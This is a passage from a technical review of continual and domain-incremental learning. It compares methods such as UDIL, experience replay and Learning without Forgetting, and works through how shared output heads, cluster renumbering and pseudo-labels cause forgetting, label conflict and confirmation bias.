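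Shi and Wang compared the methods on four sequences. One consists of artificial clusters of points in 20 domains. Two use MNIST and have 20 domains each. One of these shuffles the pixels in a different fixed way for each domain, and the other rotates the digits a little further with each domain. The last sequence, Seq-CORe50, has photographs of 50 household objects in 11 settings. The table gives the final average accuracy over all domains, in percent.

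| Method | Clusters | Shuffled MNIST | Rotated MNIST | Seq-CORe50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 52.3 | 70.1 | 47.8 | 31.8 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 51.5 | 73.5 | 54.7 | 31.7 |
| Experience replay | 82.3 | 88.3 | 76.8 | 66.6 |
| DER++ | 79.3 | 93.0 | 84.3 | 78.6 |
| UDIL | 86.9 | 92.7 | 86.6 | 82.1 |
| All domains trained together | 91.1 | 96.4 | 97.2 | 99.1 |

The memory held 400 examples in the first three sequences and 500 in the last. By the final domain of Seq-CORe50, this left about 50 photographs per earlier setting, or one per object. Even so, plain experience replay was more than twice as accurate as fine-tuning. When the labels are true and agree across domains, a small memory prevents much of the forgetting, and most of the improvement over fine-tuning comes from simply having a memory. UDIL beat the best competing method by 2.4 points on rotated MNIST and 3.5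 on Seq-CORe50, but by only 1.0 on the clusters, where another replay method, CLS-ER, reached 85.8 percent. On shuffled MNIST, DER++ did slightly better than UDIL.

Learning without Forgetting, which has no memory, did no better than fine-tuning on the clusters and on Seq-CORe50. It did best relative to fine-tuning on the rotated digits, where neighbouring domains differ by only a few degrees. UDIL also put a high weight on the new domain's data there. Both results fit the bound, since agreement on new images should protect old domains only when the divergence is small.

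The optimised bound is always at least as tight as one with fixed weights, but that doesn't guarantee UDIL the highest accuracy, as shuffled MNIST shows. The theorem covers two classes and errors of either 0 or 1, whereas training uses smooth losses and tunes the constant in front of the sampling term. On Seq-CORe50, UDIL finished 17 points below a network trained on all domains together.

### Factories that can't keep their data

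Some companies can't keep even a small memory of old data for retraining. Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026), in *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, point to manufacturing, where data volume, governance rules or system limits often prevent it. Their method, ReCL, reconstructs examples of earlier tasks from the network's weights. Gradient descent tends to push a network towards a solution with a large margin, meaning that the boundary between classes lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The weights of such a network carry information about those examples. ReCL mixes the reconstructed examples with the current data and continues training. It can be added to other continual learning methods.

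Janetzky and colleagues tested ReCL in both class-incremental and domain-incremental learning, on three image benchmarks and a public industrial dataset. They then applied it to predictive maintenance at Bosch, with data from a high-volume precision-machining process, and to streaming data from Bosch machines. They report large gains throughout. ReCL is attractive for a factory because the model replaces the memory that UDIL needs. But if the factory deleted old data for confidentiality, keeping a network from which someone can reconstruct the data may not satisfy the confidentiality rule.

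The order in which products reach a factory also affects a model's performance. *InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark for finding visual defects, tests whether models can keep recognising faults in earlier components while adapting to new products and imaging conditions. Across several industrial datasets and task orders, performance depended on the structure of the sequence as well as the design of the detector. A manufacturer should therefore test a method on products in several different orders before relying on it.

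## Split MNIST: one output head when labels agree and when they conflict

The Split MNIST benchmark is small enough to show what happens in a single output head when a network learns one domain after another. It divides the MNIST handwritten digits into five pairs. A network learns to tell 0 from 1, then 2 from 3, and so on up to 8 from 9, without returning to an earlier pair. In the domain-incremental form, the same two outputs serve all five pairs. With the digits in their usual order, this amounts to telling even digits from odd ones, as *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning* (2023) points out.

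Each pair of digits counts as a domain. These domains are unusual because they contain different digits rather than the same objects in a new style, and van de Ven and colleagues themselves consider benchmarks of this kind less realistic for domain-incremental learning. But the labels are correct and consistent across pairs. A 3 is odd whichever pair the network is learning, so any forgetting must come from interference rather than label conflict.

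### What a shared head forgets

In *Three scenarios for continual learning*, van de Ven and Tolias (2019) trained a small network with two hidden layers of 400 units for 2,000 steps on each pair, using 128 images per step. Van de Ven and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2022 with more methods. Both studies averaged each result over 20 runs. The table shows the final accuracy over all five pairs, in percent. The last two columns show the 2022 results for the task-incremental and class-incremental versions of the problem.

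| Method | Two shared outputs, 2019 | Two shared outputs, 2022 | Separate outputs, pair known | Ten outputs, pair unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 59.2 | 60.1 | 84.3 | 19.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 64.0 | 63.0 | 99.1 | 20.6 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 65.4 | 66.9 | 99.2 | 21.2 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 71.5 | 71.2 | 99.6 | 21.9 |
| Experience replay | – | 93.8 | 99.0 | 88.8 |
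| Deep generative replay | 95.7 | 95.6 | 99.5 | 90.4 |
| All pairs trained together | 98.4 | 98.6 | 99.7 | 98.2 |

Fine-tuning's overall accuracy of 59.2 percent makes it look better than it is, because guessing gets 50 percent on an even-or-odd question. If the network classifies 99 percent of the newest pair correctly, which is plausible for such an easy task, it must average about 49 percent on the four older pairs, so it has lost practically everything it had learned about them. The same loss is easier to see with ten outputs, where fine-tuning scores 19.9 percent, which is what a network gets when it recognises only the newest two of the ten digits.

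Synaptic intelligence penalises weight changes as elastic weight consolidation does, but it estimates each weight's importance during training on a pair rather than afterwards. Both methods reach 99 percent accuracy when each pair has its own two outputs and the network is given the pair an image comes from. With a shared head, they gain only three to seven points over fine-tuning. Separate outputs make the task easier because training on 8 and 9 doesn't change the output weights for 0 and 1, so the penalty only has to protect the hidden layers. With two shared outputs, the weights that separate 0 from 1 also have to separate 8 from 9.

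Learning without Forgetting combines the true labels of the new images with the probabilities that a saved copy of the old network gives them. With $N$ pairs so far, the loss is

$$L=\frac{1}{N}L_{\text{new}}+\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)L_{\text{replay}}$$

so on the fifth pair, 80 percent of the weight is on agreement with the old network. Van de Ven and Tolias found it striking that showing a network 2s and 3s helps it remember 0s and 1s at all, and does so better than the weight penalties.

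Deep generative replay also uses the saved copy to label images, but the images come from a second network that learns to generate pictures of earlier digits. In the original form, each label is the copy's most likely class (a hard label). Van de Ven and Tolias also tried using the copy's full probabilities (soft labels), as in Learning without Forgetting, which raised accuracy from 95.7 to 96.8 percent. That version differs from Learning without Forgetting only in the replayed images, and it scored 25 points higher, so the quality of the images mattered far more than the choice between hard and soft labels.

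All these replayed labels are pseudo-labels, generated by an earlier version of the network. A single head can therefore learn from its earlier predictions without much harm if they were mostly right and the pictures resemble the old domains. The second condition is hard to meet outside MNIST. On Split CIFAR-100, a set of colour photographs of 100 kinds of object split into ten groups, generative replay with a shared head reached 20.5 percent accuracy, compared with 18.4 percent for fine-tuning and 46.9 percent for joint training. Replaying 100 stored photographs per class reached 39.0 percent.

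How well weight penalties work also depends on the benchmark. Van de Ven and Tolias also tested ten domains of Permuted MNIST, the shuffled digits that Shi and Wang used to test UDIL. Fine-tuning reached 78.5 percent, elastic weight consolidation 94.3 and synaptic intelligence 95.3, while Learning without Forgetting fell below fine-tuning, at 72.6. The shuffled domains presumably have too little in common for matching the old network's outputs on new images to preserve accuracy on old ones.

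Fine-tuning a shared head does worse when the boundaries between domains are sharp. In another version of Split MNIST, van de Ven and colleagues faded each pair of digits out while fading the next in, and brought the first pair back at the end. Fine-tuning a shared head reached 74.8 percent accuracy, presumably because the overlaps and the return of the first pair had the effect of a small amount of replay. Replay from a memory of 1,000 images still did much better, at 95.7 percent.

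### Numbering the clusters at random

Now suppose the digits are unlabelled. A clustering algorithm separates the two digits in each pair without error and numbers the groups 1 and 2, but nothing ensures that the even digit gets the same number every time. Each of the five pairs can be numbered either way, which gives $2^5=32$ combinations. Only two of them number the digits consistently by parity, with the even digit always 1 or always 2.

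With $K$ classes and $T$ domains, the chance that random numbering comes out the same everywhere is

$$\left(\frac{1}{K!}\right)^{T-1}$$

For cars, buses and bicycles in five cities, that is 1 in 1,296.

A large enough network that trains on all five pairs together can still fit any of the 32 combinations. It can learn that output 1 stands for 0, 3, 4, 7 and 9, for example, because the digits look different from one another. Van de Ven and colleagues came close to testing such labels in their 2022 experiment, where they assigned the digits to pairs at random in each run, so a pair could contain two even digits. If the order within a pair was also random, the two outputs separated even from odd digits in only 2 of 252 possible divisions. Joint training still reached 98.6 percent, compared with 98.4 percent for the fixed order, and fine-tuning did equally poorly in both.

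Random numbering does no harm here because parity isn't visible. A 2 doesn't look more like a 4 than like a 5, so the true labels are already arbitrary with respect to the images. Random numbering can do harm when members of a class resemble each other across domains. Van de Ven and colleagues give the example of a network that is trained first on cats and chickens, then on dogs and ducks, and has to tell mammals from birds. If a clustering algorithm numbers the second pair the other way round, output 1 means cats and ducks. The network can no longer use fur or feathers as a rule for both domains. It has to learn the four animals separately, so it has no basis for classifying a new animal such as a horse.

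Results on Split CIFAR-100 suggest that giving unrelated classes the same label lowers accuracy, even with joint training. The domain-incremental version has ten outputs, each standing for ten object classes grouped only by their position in a random order. Joint training reached 46.9 percent accuracy on this version and 49.8 percent with a separate output for each of the 100 classes, although that task is much harder. Converting each of the 100-output network's predictions to a group number would give the correct group at least 49.8 percent of the time.

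Clusterings are also difficult to score. Researchers usually match cluster numbers to true classes in whichever way gives the highest accuracy. If the same match must hold for all five pairs of digits, a clustering that separates every pair perfectly but numbers the clusters at random scores 100 percent in 2 of the 32 possible numberings, 80 percent in 10 and 60 percent in 20, for an average of 68.75 percent. A separate match for each pair would always give 100 percent, but applying it requires knowing which pair each test image belongs to.

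### What one training step does

The difference between interference and label conflict follows from the loss. Let $z_c$ be the head's score for class $c$ and $p_c$ the probability that the softmax formula makes of it. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the labelled class $y$:

$$L=-\log p_y=-z_y+\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The derivative of the last term with respect to $z_c$ is $e^{z_c}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$, which is $p_c$ again. The term $-z_y$ contributes −1 for the labelled class and nothing for the others. So

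$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_c}=p_c-y_c$$

where $y_c$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 otherwise. The gradient on the scores is the prediction minus the label. If the network gives "even" a probability of 0.9 and the label is "even", the gradient is −0.1 for "even" and 0.1 for "odd". If the label is "odd", it is 0.9 and −0.9, so the correction is nine times as strong and in the opposite direction.

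Each score is a product of output weights and features, $z_c=w_c\cdot\phi(x)$, leaving out the bias. With step size $\eta$, a training step on image $x$ changes $w_c$ by $-\eta\,(p_c-y_c)\,\phi(x)$. The score of an old image $x'$ therefore changes by

$$\Delta z_c(x')=-\eta\,\left(p_c(x)-y_c\right)\,\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')$$

even though $x'$ is not in the training batch. The hidden layers change as well, but this part of the effect is enough to explain interference. In the networks of van de Ven and colleagues, features are never negative, so the product $\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')$ can't be negative either. Every step on an 8 labelled "even" raises the "even" score of every old digit that shares an active feature with it, whether that digit is even or odd. Steps on 9s do the same for "odd". A 3 that has more in common with an 8 than with a 9 will drift towards "even", although no 3 ever carried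 that label.

The same gradient explains a practical problem with elastic weight consolidation, which adds the penalty

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\left(\theta_i-\hat\theta_i\right)^2$$

Here $\hat\theta_i$ is a weight after the previous domain, and its importance $F_i$ is the average squared gradient at that point. A network that gives the right class a probability of 0.999 has a score gradient of 0.001, which is 0.000001 when squared. At a probability of 0.9 the square is 0.01, or 10,000 times larger. Weights therefore appear less important when the old domain was easy. Van de Ven and Tolias suggest this is why $\lambda$ had to be several orders of magnitude larger than usual on Split MNIST. Earlier studies had not tried values that large and reported poor results even when the network was given the digit pair.

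### When the same image has two labels

Suppose now that one image appears in both domains, with label 1 in A and label 2 in B, like the minibuses that one city counts as cars and the other as buses. If a share $q$ of its appearances carries label 1, the average gradient on the score of class 1 is $p_1-q$. Joint training stops when this is zero, which happens at $p_1=q$. When the domains are equally common, the best the network can do is to give both labels a probability of 0.5. Its loss is then

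$$-\tfrac12\ln\tfrac12-\tfrac12\ln\tfrac12=\ln 2\approx 0.69$$

and half of its answers are wrong. No increase in network size or training time lowers this, since the image is the same and can only have one answer. The joint error from the bound of Ben-David and colleagues is 1 for such images. If B is three times as common as A, the optimum shifts to 0.25 and 0.75. The network then always answers 2, which is right for every copy from B and wrong for every copy from A.

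Training in sequence moves the network past the compromise to the newer label. Say the network has learned domain A and gives label 1 a probability $p_1$ of 0.99. In domain B, the label is 2, so the gradient on the score of class 1 is $p_1$, and training lowers that score as long as $p_1$ is above zero. If each step subtracts half of each score's gradient from that score, $p_1$ goes from 0.99 to 0.97, 0.93, 0.85, 0.70, 0.54 and 0.40. After the sixth step the network predicts label 2, and further training raises the probability of that label to 0.99.

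On these images, joint and sequential training both end with an average accuracy of 50 percent, but sequential training has a higher average loss. Once $p_1$ has fallen to 0.01, its loss is about 0.01 on B and 4.6 on A, an average of 2.3, compared with 0.69 for joint training.

When a shared head has forgotten an old domain, joint training can help show whether interference or label conflict is the cause. On Split MNIST, it raises accuracy from about 60 to over 98 percent, so the labels were compatible and interference caused the forgetting. If accuracy stays low, the labels may conflict, but the network may also be too small or the task too hard. Replay reduces interference for the same reason joint training does, but if the labels conflict, replaying the old ones only pulls the network back towards 0.5 and 0.5.

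In practice, images are rarely identical, and a flexible network may find an incidental detail, such as a timestamp in the corner, that shows which city a minibus is in. It can then fit both labels, but its answers depend on the timestamp and may change when the company replaces the cameras.

### What domain identity has to do

If the system is given the domain, the conflict disappears, because "minibus in A" and "minibus in B" are different inputs. The system can assign each one its own answer with a probability close to 1, and the loss can fall to zero.

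It isn't enough, however, to add the domain to the inputs of the last layer. Suppose clustering has numbered cars 1 and buses 2 in city A, and the other way round in city B. Let $s_{\text{car}}$ and $s_{\text{bus}}$ be the head's score for output 1 minus its score for output 2, and let the domain add $u_A$ or $u_B$ to this difference. Correct answers then require

$$s_{\text{car}}+u_A>0,\quad s_{\text{bus}}+u_A<0,\quad s_{\text{car}}+u_B<0,\quad s_{\text{bus}}+u_B>0$$

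Adding the first and last conditions gives $s_{\text{car}}+s_{\text{bus}}+u_A+u_B>0$. Adding the middle two gives the same sum below zero, so no values satisfy all four. An extra input to the head can make one output more likely throughout a city, but it can't swap two outputs. Swapping them requires either using the domain to select a separate head or feeding it into the network early enough for a hidden layer to combine it with the image.

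On Permuted MNIST, giving each domain its own outputs barely helped. Elastic weight consolidation scored 94.7 percent with separate outputs and 94.3 percent with a shared head. Van de Ven and Tolias suspected that knowledge of the pixel order would be more useful in the lower layers. They then used domain identity to switch off a different random set of hidden units in each domain, which improved every method they combined it with.

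When nobody supplies the domain, the system has to infer it from the image. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that this is a class-incremental problem, with domains as the classes that arrive over time. So routing requires solving the hardest of the three scenarios, where fine-tuning scored 20 percent. If an image is identical in both domains, routing can't work, and the system has to identify the domain from something else, such as the camera's serial number.

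### DeepCluster: new numbers every epoch

Some systems repeatedly renumber their labels within a single dataset. *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepCluster, which learns image features without human labels. It starts with a random network and computes features for 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of object images. The k-means algorithm then groups these features into clusters, 10,000 in the best-performing setting. The network trains for one epoch, a pass through the data, to predict each photograph's cluster number, and then the process repeats with the new features. Training picks photographs evenly across clusters, because otherwise a few large clusters could dominate and the network might learn to give the same answer for every photograph.

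The clusters themselves keep changing. Caron and colleagues compare successive clusterings $A$ and $B$ by their normalised mutual information,

$$\frac{I(A;B)}{\sqrt{H(A)\,H(B)}}$$

where $I$ is the information the two share and $H$ is the entropy of each. The value is 0 for unrelated clusterings and 1 if each determines the other. It rose during training but levelled off below 0.8, so many photographs kept moving to new groups. This measure ignores numbering altogether. If every cluster kept all its members and only the numbers changed, it would still be 1, yet an output head trained on the old numbers would be wrong almost everywhere. When 10,000 clusters get random new numbers, on average just one keeps its old number.

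DeepCluster starts each round with a fresh output layer because the order of cluster numbers is arbitrary, as *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments* (2020) and *Converge to Surprise* (2026) explain. A fresh head that gives all 10,000 clusters the same probability has a loss of $\ln 10{,}000\approx 9.2$. An old head that gives a cluster's former number 99 percent probability, and spreads the rest evenly, has a loss of about 13.8 on the new number.

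The old head would also damage the features. The gradient that reaches them is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\phi}=\sum_c\left(p_c-y_c\right)w_c$$

When the head is confident and still uses the old numbers, this is roughly the old number's weight vector minus the new number's. Training would therefore push a photograph's features away from their former cluster and towards an unrelated cluster that used to have the photograph's new number.

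DeepCluster can discard its head because its purpose is to learn features, and a new classifier is later trained on them with true labels. Caron and colleagues froze the convolutional layers of a trained network and retrained the remaining layers on ImageNet's labels. Accuracy was 44.0 percent, compared with 12.0 percent for random features and 59.7 percent for a network trained with labels from the start. In domain-incremental learning, however, users also need the head's predictions on old domains, so resetting it would make matters worse.

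Even in DeepCluster, the resets disrupt training. The 2020 paper describes an improved version that uses the k-means cluster centres as the output layer, so that cluster numbers and output weights always change together. It also introduces SwAV, which avoids separate rounds of clustering by training a set of cluster centres along with the network and assigning each batch of images to them as it arrives. A linear classifier on SwAV's frozen features reached 75.3 percent on ImageNet, with a much stronger network than the one in the 2018 experiments.

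### Recognising people across camera networks

Person re-identification combines cluster numbers with a sequence of domains. The system is given a picture of a person from one camera and has to find pictures of the same person from other cameras. Each domain is a camera network, such as the one on a particular campus, with its own lighting, viewpoints and people. Each person is a class, so a new domain brings new classes as well as a new look, and the problem is partly class-incremental.

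When pictures are unlabeled, a clustering algorithm groups those that seem to show the same person. In the simplest approach, according to *Online Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Person Re-identification* (2022), the cluster numbers serve directly as labels for fine-tuning. Each reclustering can give the same picture a different number, so its labels conflict between rounds. According to *Learn by Guessing* (2021), the loss jumps whenever this happens, which can cause catastrophic forgetting. Its method freezes the body of the network for 20 epochs while the last layer learns the new numbers, then trains the whole network. This prevents misleading gradients from the outdated head from changing the features.

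Most systems use the output layer only during training. At test time, they rank all stored pictures by how similar their features are to those of the query picture. This ranking doesn't depend on what output 17 meant in an earlier domain or round. A fixed head would also be awkward because DBSCAN, the usual clustering algorithm, doesn't fix the number of clusters in advance.

Comparing features removes the need for stable numbers, but it doesn't protect the features from interference. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of this interference in *Lifelong Unsupervised Domain Adaptive Person Re-identification with Coordinated Anti-forgetting and Adaptation*. Their network first learned from PersonX, a labelled set of computer-generated people. It then adapted to three unlabelled sets of real pictures in turn, Market-1501, CUHK-SYSU and MSMT17, with 350 people from each. The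 table shows the percentage of searches in which the top-ranked picture showed the right person.

| Method | Market, just after adapting to it | Market, after two more domains | PersonX, after all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 54.0 | 54.0 | 94.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 72.2 | 49.8 | 52.7 |
| Fine-tuning with replay | 72.5 | 57.5 | 56.3 |
| Full method | 75.2 | 70.0 | 80.7 |

After fine-tuning on all three domains, the network was worse on Market than before it had seen a single picture from there. Replaying stored pictures from a memory of 512 helped less than replay did on Split MNIST. The full method adds two things. It chooses training steps that serve the old and the new pictures together, and it keeps relations between pictures stable. For this it compares the current network with a slowly updated older version, and penalises

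$$\sum_{i,j}\left(r_{ij}^{\text{new}}-r_{ij}^{\text{old}}\right)^2$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the similarity of the features of pictures $i$ and $j$. Cluster numbers don't appear in this expression, so renumbering can't affect it. A further term makes the two versions agree on their classifier outputs.

Chen, Bremond and colleagues (2024), in *Anti-Forgetting Adaptation for Unsupervised Person Re-identification*, also avoid a fixed head during training. In place of learned output weights, they use prototypes, meaning the average features $\bar f_j$ of the pictures in each cluster $j$. For a picture with features $f$ in cluster $y$, the loss is

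$$L=-\log\frac{\exp\left(f\cdot\bar f_y/\tau\right)}{\sum_j\exp\left(f\cdot\bar f_j/\tau\right)}$$

where $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between clusters. This is cross-entropy with the prototypes as output weights. If cluster 17 becomes cluster 203, its prototype moves with it, and the loss stays exactly the same. With a learned head, the number would change while the weights stayed behind.

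Chen and colleagues trained on Market-1501, CUHK-SYSU and MSMT17 in turn, without any labelled pictures of people. They scored the final network by mean average precision, which is highest when all pictures of the right person are at the top of the ranking. On Market-1501, their method scored 60.2, while ICE, an existing method that also compares pictures with prototypes but has no mechanism for retaining earlier domains, scored 29.0. Averaged over the three domains, their method scored 54.9 and ICE 41.1. Since ICE also uses prototypes, the difference must come from the rest of their method, which stores 512 pictures with their prototypes and requires the new network to compute the same similarities among them as the old one did.

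That protection came with a lower score on the newest domain, 20.7 against ICE's 21.8. PPRL, another method without a memory, reached 32.9 there but only 29.5 on Market. On nine datasets that none of the methods had trained on, Chen and colleagues' method averaged 57.1 and ICE 41.7, so in this comparison the method that remembered old domains better also did better on new ones.

Prototypes depend on the quality of the clusters, which may merge pictures of two people in similar coats or split one person's pictures between two clusters. *Self-Reinforcing Prototype Evolution with Dual-Knowledge Cooperation for Semi-Supervised Lifelong Person Re-Identification* (2025), which works with partly labelled data, notes that these errors make forgetting worse. It clusters the new pictures with both the previous and the current network, and uses the two results to filter out doubtful pseudo-labels.

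Stored features can also go out of date. A camera system may hold features of many thousands of old pictures, computed before the latest adaptation. If the neural network has changed too much, features of new queries no longer match the stored ones, and the operator has to recompute them all. Chen and colleagues therefore also test new queries against stored features. They treat this compatibility as the same problem as forgetting, since both require the update to preserve similarities between pictures.

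## Point clouds: one head or two for pseudo-labelled data

A system that searches for people can compare features without a fixed output head, but a classifier of everyday objects needs one to name each object. If the new domain has no labels, the head has to learn from pseudo-labels, and engineers must decide whether the old and new domains should share a head. RefRec, a 2021 method for recognising 3D shapes, gives each domain its own.

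### How RefRec works

RefRec classifies point clouds, which are sets of 3D points on the surface of an object. Its source domain is labelled computer models, which are clean and complete. Its target domain is unlabelled scans of real objects, which are noisy and have parts missing where something blocked the scanner's view.

A classifier trained on the synthetic models first gives each scan a pseudo-label. Many of these labels are wrong, so RefRec checks them against the scans' shapes. It trains a reconstruction network on both domains, which compresses each point cloud into a short list of numbers, called a shape descriptor, and rebuilds the cloud from it. This training uses no class labels, so the classifier's mistakes don't affect it. Similar shapes tend to have similar descriptors, so if a scan has the pseudo-label "bench" but its descriptor closely matches those of chairs, RefRec has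 reason to correct the label.

The classifier then trains on both domains. A shared encoder computes features for both, but the source head trains on synthetic models with true labels, and the target head trains on scans with the refined pseudo-labels. The argument for separate heads is that a single head must use one boundary between chairs and benches for both domains, even if their features lie in different places.

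On PointDA-10, a benchmark with ten object classes, RefRec reached 56.5 percent accuracy on ScanNet's real scans when adapted from ModelNet's synthetic shapes, and 53.3 percent when adapted from ShapeNet's. These scores are now of historical interest. The other figures in the table come from *Topology-Aware Modeling for Unsupervised Simulation-to-Reality Point Cloud Recognition* (2025), which introduced the method in the last two rows. Self-training means training a model on its own pseudo-labels.

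| Method | ModelNet to ScanNet | ShapeNet to ScanNet |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.8 | 42.5 |
| DANN | 42.1 | 50.9 |
| RefRec (2021) | 56.5 | 53.3 |
| 2025 method, without self-training | 60.6 | 56.2 |
| 2025 method, with self-training | 62.1 | 59.3 |

RefRec's scores reflect label refinement and separate heads together, so they don't show how much the second head contributed.

### Same labels, different places

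An invented example shows what a second head can do. Suppose the encoder reduces every object to one number, roughly the width of its seat. Synthetic chairs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and synthetic benches between 2 and 3, so the source head puts its boundary at 1.5, in the middle of the gap. Scanning noise adds 0.8 to every object's number, so scanned chairs lie between 0.8 and 1.8 and scanned benches between 2.8 and 3.8. The source head therefore misclassifies 30 percent of scanned chairs as benches, because they lie above 1.5.

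Both domains label chairs the same way, so this isn't label conflict. A single boundary at 1.9 would be right for every object, though with a margin of only 0.1 on either side. If the noise added 1.5 instead, scanned chairs would overlap with synthetic benches, and no single boundary could be right in both domains. Two heads could still classify both domains correctly, with boundaries at 1.5 and 3. One head could too if a better encoder recognised scans and subtracted 1.5 from them, but no encoder can do this for the minibuses that two cities label differently.

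### Training on the mistakes

Now the engineers train on the source head's pseudo-labels, with the noise back at 0.8. The source head labels every scan below 1.5 "chair" and every scan above it "bench". A boundary at 1.5 fits these labels perfectly, so training on them leaves the same 30 percent of the chairs misclassified, whether or not the scans get their own head.

The head also becomes more confident, because when a boundary separates the labels perfectly, cross-entropy keeps falling as the probabilities on either side move closer to 0 and 1. Suppose the source head reaches 95 percent confidence at a distance of 0.3 from its boundary, and training makes the change from "chair" to "bench" three times as steep. For a scanned chair at 1.7, the probability of "bench" then rises from 88 to 99.7 percent.

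This effect is called confirmation bias. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, define it as overfitting to the network's own incorrect pseudo-labels. They found it even without domain shift. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they used labels for 4,000 images and pseudo-labelled the rest with the network. Simple pseudo-labelling gave an error of 11.4 percent, and adding mixup reduced it to 7.2 percent. Mixup trains the network on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportion, to make its predictions less confident.

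With only 500 labelled images, the error was still 32.1 percent with mixup. A batch of 100 images contained about one true label, so Arazo and colleagues set a minimum number of truly labelled images per batch. These experiments used a fixed set of images, but errors can also build up over many rounds when a model keeps adapting to a changing stream.

### Keeping only confident labels

A common remedy is to train only on pseudo-labels above a confidence threshold, often 0.95. In the example, this removes every scan within 0.3 of the source head's boundary, including all the mislabelled chairs and the correctly labelled ones between 1.2 and 1.5. The chairs between 0.8 and 1.2 remain, as do all the benches.

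Now the second head helps. A head trained only on scans puts its boundary halfway between 1.2 and 2.8, at 2.0, and gets every scan right. A shared head also has to fit the synthetic benches, which start at 2, so its boundary moves only to 1.6.

| Training labels | Head | Boundary | Scanned chairs called benches |
|---|---|---|---|
| True source labels only | Source head | 1.5 | 30% |
| Source labels and all pseudo-labels | Shared or separate | 1.5 | 30% |
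| Source labels and confident pseudo-labels | Shared | 1.6 | 20% |
| Source labels and confident pseudo-labels | Separate | 2.0 | 0% |

The threshold has to be applied before the head trains on its mistakes. After the unfiltered round described above, the head's confidence reaches 95 percent only 0.1 from the boundary, so two-thirds of the mistaken chairs would pass. Pseudo-labels can also be added too early, before the network has learned the source well. *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?* (2026), a study of sentiment classification, therefore adds them only in the last two of five epochs, again with a threshold of 0.95.

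The example favours thresholds because all the mistakes lie near the boundary. *Cycle Self-Training for Domain Adaptation* (Liu, Wang and Long, 2021) tested how well confidence separates right from wrong pseudo-labels on VisDA-2017, where the source is synthetic images of 12 kinds of object and the target is photographs. A correct label had higher confidence than a wrong one 89 percent of the time without domain shift, but only 78 percent of the time with it. Chance would be 50 percent.

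Thresholds also change the class proportions. If the example has 100 scanned chairs and 100 scanned benches, only 40 chairs pass but all the benches do, so chairs make up 29 percent of the training labels instead of half. *Domain-Adaptive Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding for Image Classification* (2026) analyses how stricter filtering makes labels more reliable but covers fewer samples. Several methods try to correct the imbalance. *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels* (2022) adjusts the margin of each class to offset false majorities, and *A Multi-View Consistency Framework with Semi-Supervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) tracks confidence separately for each class, so that classes with overconfident predictions don't crowd out ambiguous ones.

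After a severe shift, some classes may get no pseudo-labels at all. Rai, Jangid and colleagues (2026) address this problem for point clouds in *3D-BBDA*. They avoid retraining, because errors in pseudo-labels accumulate, and instead combine the unchanged source classifier's predictions with a comparison to prototypes, here averaged over the scans that share a pseudo-label. For a class with no pseudo-labelled scans, they take the prototype from slightly perturbed copies of the target data.

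On ModelNet-40C, which has 15 kinds of corruption, this lowered the average error of a standard classifier from 35.9 to 32.1 percent. But with stray background points, the error fell only from 95.3 to 93.6 percent. A method that built its prototypes from source data had an error of 80.8 percent there, so prototypes from pseudo-labels are a poor choice when almost all the labels are wrong.

### Errors between particular classes

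A head gives the same output for the same features, so it mislabels particular kinds of object. In the example, it labels every chair wider than 1.5 "bench", and no other scan contradicts that label. Training could correct for wrong labels if they fell on chairs at random. At every width, 70 percent of chairs would then be labelled "chair", so the head would learn a probability of 0.7 for that label and still classify them correctly.

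*When Source-Free Domain Adaptation Meets Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023) calls such noise unbounded and shows that it can arise when a source model labels a shifted target. *Safe-Subspace Pseudo-Label Refinement for Source-Free Graph Domain Adaptation* (2026) points out that the proof assumes a highly structured shift and treats the target as a whole, so it doesn't rule out parts of the target where pseudo-labels are safe. The 2023 paper also offers a partial remedy. Early in training, a network may still predict the right class for a mislabelled image before it memorises the wrong one, so penalising departures from its early predictions can help.

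One sign of structured error is a distorted mix of classes. Let $c_i$ be the true share of class $i$ and $c_i'$ its share among the pseudo-labels. Liu and colleagues prove that

$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\;\tfrac12\sum_i\left|c_i-c_i'\right|$$

because every excess label in one class must belong to an object from another. In the example, the unfiltered pseudo-labels are 35 percent chairs and 65 percent benches, so at least 15 percent are wrong, which is exactly the error rate. On VisDA-2017, this lower bound stayed near 0.26 throughout standard self-training. The error rate kept falling, but accuracy could not exceed 74 percent while the proportions remained that distorted.

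Diamant, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *De-Confusing Pseudo-Labels in Source-Free Domain Adaptation*, looked at which classes get mixed up. On VisDA-2017, the main errors were trucks labelled as cars, cars and buses labelled as trucks, and people labelled as skateboards. Their method learns a matrix $T$, in which $t_{ij}$ is the probability that an object of true class $j$ gets pseudo-label $i$:

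$$p(\tilde y\mid x)=T\,p(y\mid x)$$

Here $\tilde y$ is the pseudo-label and $y$ the true class. Training compares the pseudo-labels with the left side of the equation, while the network's final prediction is $p(y\mid x)$. If $T$ records that 30 percent of chairs are labelled "bench", the network can classify a group of similar scans as chairs with certainty and still fit pseudo-labels that are 70 percent "chair" and 30 percent "bench".

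Many combinations of matrix and network fit the same pseudo-labels, so Diamant and colleagues favour a matrix with small diagonal entries and keep it close to an estimate from the labelling model's probabilities. They assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. The chairs above 1.5 break that assumption because they always get the wrong label.

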